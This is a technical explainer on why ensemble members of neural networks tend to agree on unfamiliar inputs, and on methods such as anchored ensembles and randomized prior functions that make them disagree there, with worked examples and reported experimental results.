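# Methods for making ensembles disagree away from the training data

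## Why do separately trained networks often agree where they have no data?

An ensemble is a set of machine learning models trained for the same task. Its members are usually neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes until the outputs match known answers. Each member makes its own prediction for a new input, and the ensemble's answer is the average of these predictions. Practitioners often treat the spread of the predictions, meaning how much they disagree, as a warning. If five networks trained on the same chest X-rays give five different diagnoses for a new patient, a doctor has reason to distrust all of them.

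Disagreement among ensemble members matters most as a warning on off-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, where a single network can be confidently wrong. Separately trained members often agree on these inputs, even though fitting the same data gives them no obvious reason to, so several training methods deliberately make them differ there. Researchers still dispute whether this induced disagreement indicates real error or only arbitrary variation that depends on a random seed or a penalty weight rather than on how uncertain the right answer is.

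### What the spread is supposed to measure

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the version of deep ensembles now in general use. Each ensemble consists of several copies of one network design, five by default, which differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples. These differences were enough for good performance, and the ensembles' predicted uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar data. Bagging, an older method that trains each member on its own resample of the data, made results worse, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. A July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg), still rates deep ensembles the gold standard.

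The usual justification is Bayesian. A learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions (or weights) that might be right. Updating the prior on the data makes some functions more probable and others less, and the result is called the posterior. A Bayesian prediction averages over every function in the posterior, weighted by its probability. Where the probable functions give different answers, there is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which function is right. More data can in principle remove this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty due to noise. For example, the outcome of a coin toss stays uncertain even for someone who knows everything about the coin. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the distinction is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as noise under one choice of model and features and as epistemic uncertainty under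 another.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network of useful size, so researchers treat the members of an ensemble as a few samples from it, although their training doesn't guarantee that they are.

For numerical predictions, each member of the ensemble outputs a mean and a noise variance. The ensemble's total variance is the average of the noise variances plus the variance of the means, and the variance of the means measures the disagreement. If two members predict 3 and 7, each with a noise variance of 1, the noise is 1, the disagreement is 4 and the total variance is 5.

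For classification the formula uses entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is: H = −Σ p ln p, in units called nats. Disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the identity of the member, that is, how much knowing which member made a prediction would reduce uncertainty about the answer. With two members and two possible labels:

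| Probability each member gives to label A | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average prediction, 0.5, and differ only in disagreement. In the top row, the members make fairly confident but opposite predictions, so one of them must be wrong. In the middle row, both members give even odds. The bottom row is the problem case, because the disagreement score is zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. A cruder measure ignores the probabilities and counts how often two members predict different labels.

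To test whether a score picks out unfamiliar inputs, researchers usually report its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. It depends only on the ranking, so it need not fall when disagreement shrinks everywhere.

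None of these measures compares a new input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, concludes that experiments are needed to verify whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. It adds that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

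### One dataset, two rules

Suppose a network must tell handwritten threes from eights, and in the training images every three is red and every eight is green. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would both classify every training image correctly, and new images made the same way would not distinguish them. But the rules would disagree on a green three, which the colour rule would classify as an eight and the shape rule as a three.

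Data like these are underspecified because functions that differ on other inputs fit them equally well. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) formalize this as the set of functions whose expected error on the training distribution is below some small ε, so further examples from that distribution give no reason to prefer one of these functions over another. Their real-world example is a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place as treatment. A classifier can learn to spot the drain and then do badly on patients who have not yet been treated. The drain is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, as does the colour of the digits if shape is what matters.

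An ensemble that reflected this ambiguity would have some members that classify by colour and some that classify by shape, and they would disagree on a green three, roughly as in the top row of the table. In practice, the members usually agree, as in the bottom row.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that recombined the cues, to see which cue each prediction relied on. They used a plain feedforward network, a convolutional ResNet and a Vision Transformer, each trained from ten random starts. All three relied far more on colour than on any other cue. On the other cues, the feedforward network and the transformer had 33.3% accuracy, which is chance with three labels, and the ResNet did slightly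 better. The random start made little difference, so an ensemble of those runs would mostly have agreed about a recoloured triangle, labelling it by its colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that the weight settings that implement the colour rule take up far more of the space of possible weights than those for the other cues, so a random start usually leads to one of them.

This tendency is generally called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs in order to use it. They showed that networks trained by gradient descent can rely on the simplest feature alone, and proved this for a small network with one hidden layer. In a more realistic test, they stacked a digit above a photograph, each of which indicated the label. Large image networks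 used only the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Their appendix on ensembles includes one case where random starts work and one where they fail. In one synthetic dataset, all features were equally simple. Members from different starts relied on different features, and where a single network scored about 75%, ensembles of five and ten improved on it by roughly 15% and 20%. The other dataset had one simple but noisy feature among many complex, noise-free ones. Every member relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same inputs, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. Random starts seem to vary which feature a network uses when several are equally easy to learn, but do little when one is easier than the rest. The datasets are artificial and the scores are for test data like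 the training data, but the effect should if anything be stronger away from the training data, where the ignored features are the ones that would have shown that an input was unusual.

More data does not necessarily change which rule networks learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description length for a rule is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself, plus N times the average number of extra bits needed per example because its predictions are imperfect, where N is the number of training examples. On coloured digits, colour was the simpler rule and shape the more accurate one, and networks moved from colour to shape once N was large enough for shape's accuracy to outweigh its complexity. Across their experiments, predicted and observed switching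 points correlated at 0.976. With the red threes and green eights, both rules predict perfectly, so the second term is zero for both at any N, and adding more such data would never make shape the shorter description.

Which features are easy to learn also depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer, on images of digits that carry a spurious pixel. Networks trained with gradient descent favoured whichever feature was dominant, while those trained with Muon learned both at the same time. Learning both weakens each network's bias toward the dominant feature, but it does not by itself make the networks disagree, because members that all combine colour and shape in the same proportions will still give the same answer to a green three.

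### Why different starting points can end in the same function

Simplicity bias explains why ensemble members are drawn to the same answer. Standard training doesn't push them away from it, because no term in a member's update depends on the other members. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that a standard ensemble has only three sources of variety: the random starting weights, the noise from computing each update on a small batch of examples, and the number of separate local optima where training can stop.

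Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. An ensemble can therefore look diverse in weight space but be nearly redundant in function space, where networks are compared by their outputs on chosen inputs.

D'Angelo and Fortuin argue that larger networks are more likely to agree where they have no data. A local optimum can trap training only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of hidden units grows. Large networks are therefore less sensitive to their initial weights.

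In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) trained ten-member ensembles of small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and widened the hidden layers step by step. Accuracy barely changed, but disagreement fell, both on digits and on pictures of clothing and house numbers, which were not in the training data. He proposes that a wide network already averages over many sub-networks inside itself. Averages of large samples from the same pool resemble one another, so wide networks have little left to disagree about. In support, he cut ten sub-networks out of a single wide network and recovered nearly the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble. He calls this consistent with the hypothesis but not proof of it, which is fair, especially since he selected the sub-networks to differ from one another. He also describes a speculative link to the theory of infinitely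 wide networks, in which training leads to the same function from every random start, under suitable conditions on initialization and learning rate.

In Kirsch's results, the AUROC for telling digits from clothing rose slightly as the networks widened and disagreement shrank. Disagreement shrank most on the familiar digits, so the clothing images still tended to rank above them. A detector with a fixed threshold would have stopped flagging unfamiliar inputs, but ranking inputs by disagreement would have worked as well as before. This may not hold for other datasets, since Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked deterioration with the same kind of ensemble on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

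Separately trained networks do not always agree, however. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared four-member ensembles of a three-layer network on MNIST. The members of the ordinary deep ensemble differed on shifted and unfamiliar images, while those of BatchEnsemble, a variant whose members share most of their weights to save resources, were nearly identical. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, tend to learn similar functions even from different starting weights. How much members agree evidently depends on the data and the design, so it has to be measured case by case.

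One way to try to force variety is to train each new member with extra weight on the examples that earlier members got wrong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this can't help on some datasets because the earlier members make no mistakes. In the dataset of red threes and green eights, for example, the colour rule classifies every example correctly. The paper describes finding a general way to encourage diversity among members as still an open problem.

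### Agreement while errors grow: graph networks

The most systematic recent evidence of ensemble members agreeing when they should not comes from graph neural networks. These work on data made up of connected items (nodes), such as molecules or road maps. Most use message passing, in which each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (May 2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy tested standard deep ensembles of these networks on eight datasets, with five members per ensemble and ten independent runs. Ensembles of ten members gave nearly the same results.

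In the regression tasks, the ratio of epistemic to noise variance was well below 1. Vieira and colleagues contrast this with a ratio of roughly 5 that Kendall and Gal reported for computer vision in 2017, though the comparison is rough because tasks can differ in how noisy they are. In the classification tasks, the disagreement term rarely exceeded a tenth of the maximum possible entropy. The practical benefit of ensembles was correspondingly small. In classification, they raised the likelihood of the true answers by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% in the image benchmarks that made deep ensembles popular. In regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most 14%, and it came mostly from better average predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

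Vieira and colleagues then made two of the tasks harder by testing on nodes from more tightly knit neighbourhoods than those in training. Performance fell considerably, with the share of variance explained (R²) dropping from 0.599 to 0.360 on one dataset and average precision from 0.617 to 0.474 on the other. The ensemble's gain in likelihood still stayed below 3% on the first and below 1% on the second. Such a small gain is more circumstantial evidence of agreement for regression, but it is close to direct evidence for classification, where averaging brings no gain over the typical member exactly when all members give the true label the same probability.

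The clearest example comes from predicting traffic speeds between measured points on a road network. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere except for occasional spikes at the measured points, where it should have been lowest. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that accounts for distance on the map, became less certain farther from those points. On a score that penalizes misplaced confidence, where lower is better, the Gaussian process got 0.98, a constant prediction got 1.37, and the ensemble got 2.39.

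The members had not simply found the same weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave something worse than a single member, as one would expect if they sat in different places and computed nearly the same function. To explain how that happens, Vieira and colleagues prove a bound for tasks that predict a value at each node. Consider how far one member departs from the ensemble average. At the training nodes the departure is close to zero, because every member fits the labels. Message passing makes predictions change little from one node to the next, so the departure cannot grow much either, except at nodes with poor connections to the training nodes. If the fit is exact,

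total disagreement ≤ (ρ − E) / λ

where ρ caps the expected roughness of the predictions (the sum of squared differences across connections), E is the least roughness that fitting the labels requires, and λ is larger when the other nodes are well connected to the training nodes. Smooth predictions leave little roughness to spare, and only the spare part can become disagreement.

This cause is specific to graphs and differs from a preference for colour over shape. Both lead separately trained networks to agree away from the training data, which suggests that such agreement has more than one cause and that no single method will prevent it in every case.

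Four kinds of method try to add the missing variety. Anchored ensembles draw a random weight vector, called an anchor, for each member and pull the member's weights towards it during training. Randomized prior functions add the output of a fixed, untrained random network to each member's trainable output. Repulsive ensembles, such as those of D'Angelo and Fortuin, add a term to the training update that pushes similar members apart. Methods like that of Lee and colleagues train members to fit the labelled data while giving different answers on a set of unlabelled inputs. For the coloured digits, these inputs could be green threes and red eights.

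## What does anchoring each member to its own random weights achieve?

Anchoring is a change to weight decay, a common guard against overfitting. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ/N) ‖θ‖²

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the right answer for example i, ŷᵢ is the network's prediction, θ is the list of its weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, if the prior on the weights is a normal distribution centred on zero, the weights that minimize this loss are the most probable ones given the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

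A single network benefits from the penalty, which encourages smooth functions. In an ensemble it does harm as well, because it pulls every member towards zero and so towards the others. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, describe the resulting dilemma: without the penalty the members may overfit, and with it they may differ too little. Their solution is to keep the penalty but give it a different centre for each member. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, develop the method further. For member j, the anchored loss is

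lossⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢⱼ)² + (1/N) Σₖ (σ²/vₖ) (θⱼₖ − aⱼₖ)²

where ŷᵢⱼ is member j's prediction for example i, θⱼₖ is its k-th weight, aⱼₖ is the k-th entry of its anchor, σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and vₖ is the prior variance of the k-th weight. The pull towards the anchor is strong if the answers are noisy or the prior is narrow. Each new example adds a term to the first sum but not to the second, so the data outweigh the anchor as the dataset grows. For classification, cross-entropy (the usual loss for predicted probabilities) replaces the squared error, and 1/(2vₖ) replaces σ²/vₖ.

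The full procedure is short:

1. Choose a prior mean and variance for each weight, and estimate the noise variance σ².
2. Draw one anchor per member from the prior and keep it fixed.
3. Give each member its own random starting weights. The 2018 version used the starting weights themselves as the anchor, but drawing the two separately worked better in later experiments.
4. Train each member on the whole training set with its own anchored loss.
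5. For a new input, combine the members' predictions as in a standard ensemble, with σ² as the noise variance if they are numerical.

Pearce and colleagues mostly used five to ten members, trained separately as in a standard ensemble. The members stay different only because their anchors differ.

### Exact posterior samples from a linear model

The justification for random anchors comes from linear regression, where a closely related procedure gives exact samples from the posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for a model that predicts θ·x, the weighted sum of the inputs. The noise is normal with variance σ², and the prior on each weight is normal with variance v. To get one sample, draw a weight vector a from the prior and add fresh noise of variance σ² to every answer, which gives noisy targets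 ỹᵢ. Then find the θ that minimizes

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/v) ‖θ − a‖²

Repeating this with new draws gives independent samples from the true posterior. The same result has another form, which adds a drawn function instead of pulling weights to a draw. Find the θ that minimizes

Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − a·xᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + (σ²/v) ‖θ‖²

and use a + θ as the sample. Here a·x is a fixed random function, and the trained part learns whatever that function leaves unexplained, under ordinary weight decay. Writing θ − a in place of θ turns this expression into the earlier one, so for a linear model the two are the same calculation.

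Pulling each member's weights toward a random draw gives anchored ensembles, while adding a randomly drawn function to each member's output gives randomized prior functions. The two methods differ for a neural network because adding the outputs of two networks is not the same as adding their weights. Osband and colleagues found that randomized prior functions work significantly better in deep reinforcement learning.

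Pearce and colleagues call this family of methods randomised MAP sampling. Each method repeatedly adds noise to the loss and finds the most probable weights, then treats the collected solutions as samples from the posterior. The idea is older than either paper, and *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits a version called "sample-then-optimise" to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. It also shows how to move the target noise into the penalty term, whose exact gradient can be computed without going through the data.

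### What is lost without noisy targets

Anchored ensembles, as Pearce and colleagues define them, randomize the anchors but leave the targets alone. A model with one weight shows the cost. Suppose the prior on the weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data alone would put the weight at some value m with variance 0.25. Precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, so the posterior has precision 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 0.2. A member with anchor a settles at the precision-weighted average of m and a:

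(4m + a)/5 = 0.8m + 0.2a

The anchors average to zero, so the members' weights average to 0.8m, which is the correct posterior mean. But the anchors have variance 1, so the members' weights have variance 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, a fifth of the true value. Noisy targets make m vary too, with variance 0.25, which adds 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16 and brings the total to the correct 0.2.

If the data don't constrain the weight at all, only the anchor pulls on it. Each member's weight then settles exactly at its anchor, so the members' weights have the full prior variance.

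| Weight | True posterior variance | Anchors only | Anchors and noisy targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed by the data | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Left free by the data | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For one weight, the variance from anchoring alone is the true posterior variance squared, then divided by the prior variance. Anchoring therefore understates uncertainty most when the data almost fully determine the weight, and not at all when the data provide no information about it.

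With several weights, anchoring also tends to make the correlations between them too large. In a three-weight example from the 2020 paper, the true posterior variances were 0.95, 0.59 and 0.64, while anchoring gave 0.49, 0.22 and 0.22. One correlation was 0.59 under anchoring, compared with a true value of 0.32.

Pearce and colleagues derive a way to correct the bias without changing the targets, by drawing the anchors from a wider distribution than the prior. In the one-weight example, anchors with variance 5 would give the ensemble a variance of 0.2² × 5 = 0.2. But the right width depends on how tightly the data constrain each weight, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. They therefore draw the anchors from the prior and accept the bias.

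### The weights that matter far from the data

Pearce and colleagues call a weight an extrapolation parameter if it does not affect how well the network fits the training data but can change its predictions elsewhere. In their example of handwritten digits, some corner pixels are blank in every training image, so the weights attached to them receive no input during training. Those weights would affect the prediction for a test image with a mark in the corner.

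Weight decay drives these idle weights to zero in every member, so all the members ignore the mark. Anchoring leaves the weights at random values that differ between members, so the members respond to the mark differently. Training with no penalty would leave the weights at their starting values, so a plain deep ensemble also keeps some variety here. But those starting values come from a scheme meant to make training work, whereas the anchors come from a stated prior, and the members disagree by the right amount only if that prior is right.

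Hidden layers can also contain weights that have no effect on the network's output for the training data. Many hidden units output zero until their input passes a threshold. If a unit stays off for all the training data, its outgoing weight has no effect until an unfamiliar input switches the unit on. More of these weights affect the output as inputs move away from the data, and these are the weights for which anchoring gives the correct variance.

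Anchoring is also exact when weights are perfectly correlated in the posterior, meaning that the data fix some combination of them and leave the rest unconstrained. The red threes and green eights from the previous section are an example if the model is linear. Let c be a colour score and s a shape score, both +1 for a typical three and −1 for a typical eight, and let the model output w₁c + w₂s. In training, c always equals s, so the data constrain only the sum w₁ + w₂. A green three has c = −1 and s = +1, so the output is w₂ − w₁. Weight decay splits the sum evenly between the two weights, so every member outputs 0. With anchoring, each member keeps the difference between its two random anchor weights. If the prior variance of each weight is 1, the members' outputs have a variance of 2, which is the true posterior variance.

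This calculation assumes the model already has both scores. A deep network would first have to learn to compute the shape score, and simplicity bias may prevent that. An anchor is only a list of random weights, so it doesn't favour a useful shape detector. Pearce and colleagues' experiments don't include a dataset with a known spurious feature, so they don't show whether anchoring would help with one.

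### How far the theory holds for real networks

Most of these results assume that the likelihood, as a function of the weights, has the shape of a normal distribution, which is generally false for neural networks. Pearce and colleagues checked this locally by freezing all but one weight of a trained network, varying that weight over a small range and plotting the likelihood. The curves looked roughly normal, but this is weak support because one-weight slices don't show how the weights vary together. Networks also have many separate optima, and different members end up at different ones. Pearce and colleagues believe, but don't prove, that many of these optima are interchangeable, and they saw no harm from them in their plots.

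The result for extrapolation parameters is more robust, because its proof assumes nothing about the likelihood's shape except that it is flat in the weight concerned. But it does not guarantee the right variance for a whole prediction, which also depends on weights that the data constrain.

Statisticians who work on inverse problems (recovering a cause from indirect measurements) use the same trick under the name randomize-then-optimize. Outside the simple linear case, they treat each randomized solution as a proposal and add a step that accepts or rejects it, so that the final samples follow the true posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Linear Inverse Problems with Besov Prior* and *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, both from 2025, describe this procedure. Anchored ensembles omit the extra step, though Pearce and colleagues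 acknowledge that including it would be more accurate but require more computation.

Very wide networks may come closer to the linear case. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) shows that a linear approximation of a wide network, trained with regularization, gives the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noisy observations. The trained weights still depend on the random initial weights. But the analysis concerns a single network's output, so it supports conclusions about the centre of an ensemble's predictions more than about their spread.

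### Comparisons with Gaussian processes and standard ensembles

On small problems, anchored ensembles can be checked against a Gaussian process, which allows exact Bayesian inference and matches an infinitely wide Bayesian network. Pearce and colleagues found that the ensembles closely reproduced the Gaussian process's predictions and uncertainty on one-dimensional toy data. On a set of 506 Boston house prices, the gap between the two shrank as the networks became wider and more numerous, but a little remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 hidden units each. The understated variance would explain a gap like this, since adding members only gives a more precise estimate of a distribution that is too narrow.

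*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Lorsung, 2021), a master's thesis, covers anchored ensembles and compares several methods with a Gaussian process. In one dimension, every method matched the Gaussian process's uncertainty well except Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time. Because nearly every method did well, the comparison provides little evidence of any particular advantage from anchoring.

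Pearce and colleagues also compared anchored ensembles with published results for deep ensembles on ten standard regression benchmarks. The score was the negative log-likelihood of the test answers, where lower is better. Anchored ensembles did much better on three datasets with almost no noise (0.96 against 1.38 on Energy, −7.17 against −5.63 on Naval and 0.37 against 1.18 on Yacht). They did slightly better on one other dataset and worse on six, most clearly on Song (3.60 against 3.35). The deep ensembles estimated a separate noise level for each input and the anchored ones did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring.

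These benchmarks are a poor test of off-distribution behaviour because their test points come from the same distribution as the training data. Pearce and colleagues report that one network with weight decay and a constant variance scored 0.57 on Energy, better than either five-member ensemble. They conclude that this raises questions about the benchmarks.

Their classification experiments are more relevant. They trained five-member ensembles on eight of the ten classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and counted how often the averaged prediction gave some class a probability of at least 90%, which is always a mistake on images from outside the eight classes.

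| Images | No penalty | Weight decay | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.733 | 0.634 | 0.631 |
| Held-out class: sneakers | 0.781 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| Held-out class: trousers | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.325 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR) | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Clothing with inverted brightness | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.025 |
| Random noise | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.006 |

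Anchoring made little difference on the two held-out kinds of clothing, and on trousers it did worse than weight decay. It helped most on inverted images and noise, which brighten background pixels that are usually dark in training. This is consistent with the benefit coming mainly from weights that the training data rarely affect.

A test on film reviews fits the same pattern. Anchoring barely changed the share of confident predictions on news text compared with weight decay (0.049 against 0.051), but cut it from 0.055 to 0.009 on random strings of the rarest words in the vocabulary. Pearce and colleagues report similar results for a convolutional network with about nine million weights. On the clothing pictures, accuracy was 88.0% with anchors, 87.8% with weight decay and 89.0% with no penalty.

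These figures measure the confidence of the average prediction, which can be low even when the members agree. The experiments show that anchored ensembles make fewer confident mistakes on strange inputs, but not how much of the improvement comes from the disagreement that anchoring induces.

Results in reinforcement learning were mixed. In their 2018 experiments, Pearce and colleagues found that anchoring gave no improvement over an ordinary ensemble on Cart Pole, a simple balancing task. They suggest that protection against overfitting may not help in a task without noise. On a related task with added noise, the 2020 paper found that every method performed worse as the noise increased, but anchored ensembles held up best.

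### Recent uses

Researchers still use anchoring in applied work, sometimes in modified form. Mezrag, Sznajder and Wagner (2026), in *Extraction of DVCS amplitudes off the nucleon*, applied it to collisions in which an electron scatters off a proton or neutron and a photon comes out. They fitted 100 copies of each model, each with its own random anchor and its own noisy version of the measurements, which are the two sources of randomness in the linear theory. They chose anchoring because, in their account, ordinary weight decay gives unreliably small uncertainties where there are no data.

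Mezrag and colleagues set the strength of the pull toward the anchors by checking how well the models fitted simulated data, and settled on 0.01 for one model and 0.1 for the other. In the linear theory, the noise and prior variances determine this number. A good fit also can't confirm that the spread is right where there are no measurements. If the data don't constrain a weight at all, any positive strength eventually pulls it to its anchor, so the spread depends on how widely the anchors are scattered. The strength also affects the spread of weights that the data partly constrain. The paper applies the method but doesn't compare it with plain ensembles.

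Kazemian, Farhani and Yazdi (2025) also use the term "anchored ensemble" in *An uncertainty-aware physics-informed neural network solution for the Black-Scholes equation*, but for a quite different method. They train one network to price financial options, then fine-tune 30 copies of it, all anchored to that first network's weights. A shared anchor pulls the members together, just as weight decay does, so only random seeds and resampled training batches make them differ. For a European option, which the holder can exercise only at expiry, the uncertainty was a few cents and the average error was about five cents. For American options, which the holder can exercise at any time, errors reached $0.30 at expiry for share prices near the exercise price.

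## What does adding a fixed random function to each member achieve?

A randomized prior function acts directly on a member's predictions by adding the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. An anchor acts on the member's weights, so its effect on the predictions depends on how training moves those weights. With a randomized prior function, training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data, so the members agree on the training inputs regardless of their random networks. On other inputs, nothing forces the trainable network to compensate for the random one, so the members can differ.

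Osband and colleagues build each member k in five steps:

1. Give the trainable network fₖ random starting weights, using a standard scheme.
2. Make a noisy copy of the dataset, either by adding normally distributed noise to the answers or by resampling the examples at random (bootstrapping).
3. Draw a second network pₖ with random weights and freeze it.
4. Train fₖ so that fₖ(x) + pₖ(x) fits the noisy copy.
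5. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

For a linear model with weight decay, this method is the exact posterior sampler from the previous section, and the noisy copies serve the same purpose as the noisy targets there.

Most versions multiply the frozen network's output by a constant β, the prior scale, so the prediction is fₖ(x) + βpₖ(x). *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), which applies the method with 100 small members, treats β as expressing prior belief, with a higher value meaning more uncertainty. The user chooses β, and nothing in the method ensures that it matches the true uncertainty.

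### When every observed reward is zero

Osband and colleagues designed the method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their agents use networks that estimate each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it.

Suppose an agent has visited many states and never received a reward, so every training target is zero. A plain ensemble can fit these targets by predicting zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. All members then predict the same value for those states, and the agent has no reason to explore them. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample also consists of zeros.

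With a fixed prior function pₖ added to its output, member k's trainable network has to learn −pₖ on the visited states, so the sum of the two is zero there. In unvisited states, the sum may be positive for some members and negative for others. An agent that follows a member with a high value for an unvisited state will go to that state.

Osband and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven evenly spaced points, where the answer is 5 at the rightmost point and zero at the rest. A plain ensemble had almost no uncertainty anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble became uncertain to the right of the data, since some resamples omit the last point, but stayed almost certain to the left of the data, since the points on that side were all zero. They note that either kind of prior, an anchor or an added function, fixes this.

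The argument assumes that the trainable network does not generalize too well. If it learned −pₖ everywhere instead of only on the data, the sum would be zero everywhere and the prior would add no disagreement. For example, suppose the trainable part is a straight line and the data are two points, at x = 0 and x = 1, both with target zero. Each member draws its own random number a.

| Frozen function | Line that cancels it on the data | Sum at x = 0.5 | Sum at x = 2 |
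|---|---|---|---|
| ax | −ax | 0 | 0 |
| ax² | −ax | −0.25a | 2a |

Training removes the straight prior entirely, but with the curved one, the members still disagree both between the data points and beyond them. The remaining disagreement is the part of the random function that the trainable network does not infer from the data.

Random networks can be closer to the first row than their users intend. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the initial Q-values of ten members with random priors over a one-dimensional state and got nearly straight lines. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that small two-layer prior networks were also roughly linear. On a regression task with clustered data, ensembles with these priors lost their uncertainty between clusters, as plain ensembles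 did.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the random network with a sum of m cosine waves that have random frequencies ωᵢ and phases bᵢ:

p(x) = √(2/m) Σᵢ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Diaz-Bone and colleagues draw the frequencies so that p approximates a Gaussian process in which the correlation between the values at two inputs is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a chosen length scale. The correlation is 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, where the two values are almost independent. With this prior, the ensemble stayed uncertain in the gaps, and more so farther from the data. But the user also has to choose a length scale, and distance between inputs has to be a sensible measure of similarity. They acknowledge that this assumption may become limiting for high-dimensional inputs.

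### The chain, the cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

In the 2018 experiments, the agent picked one member at random for each episode and took that member's highest-valued actions throughout. This is a form of Thompson sampling, in which the probability of choosing an action equals the probability that it is the best one. Each recorded step had a 50% chance of entering each member's training data.

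Each member also computed its own training targets by adding the observed reward to its own estimate for the next state. If state 1 always leads to state 2 without a reward, the value of state 1 is as uncertain as the value of state 2. If a model for state 1 is trained with squared error on independent random draws of state 2's value, it learns only their average and loses the uncertainty. When each member uses its own estimate instead, the members' disagreement about state 2 carries back to state 1. The agent can then head for an unfamiliar state that is many steps away.

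The chain task tests this ability. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and falls one row per step while moving left or right. The action that moves it right varies randomly from cell to cell. Each move to the right incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right at every step gets the reward of 1, for a total of 0.99. Every other strategy earns zero or less. Undirected exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to learn the best strategy.

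Osband and colleagues tested grid sizes N from 5 to 60, using 20-member ensembles, five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. They compared bootstrapped ensembles with no prior, with anchored weights and with added prior functions. All three did much better than an agent that explored through occasional random actions, but only the ensemble with added priors scaled to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, which is 216,000 for N = 60, while 2ᴺ is about 10¹⁸. Tuning the strength of the anchoring made little difference. An agent that earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited states also did much worse than the ensemble with added priors, even when the bonus was based on exact visit counts.

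The random functions almost never encode a good strategy themselves. They only need to make at least one member's estimate in each new state high enough for getting there to seem worthwhile. If each of 20 members independently had an even chance of a positive or negative estimate, the chance that none was positive would be about one in a million.

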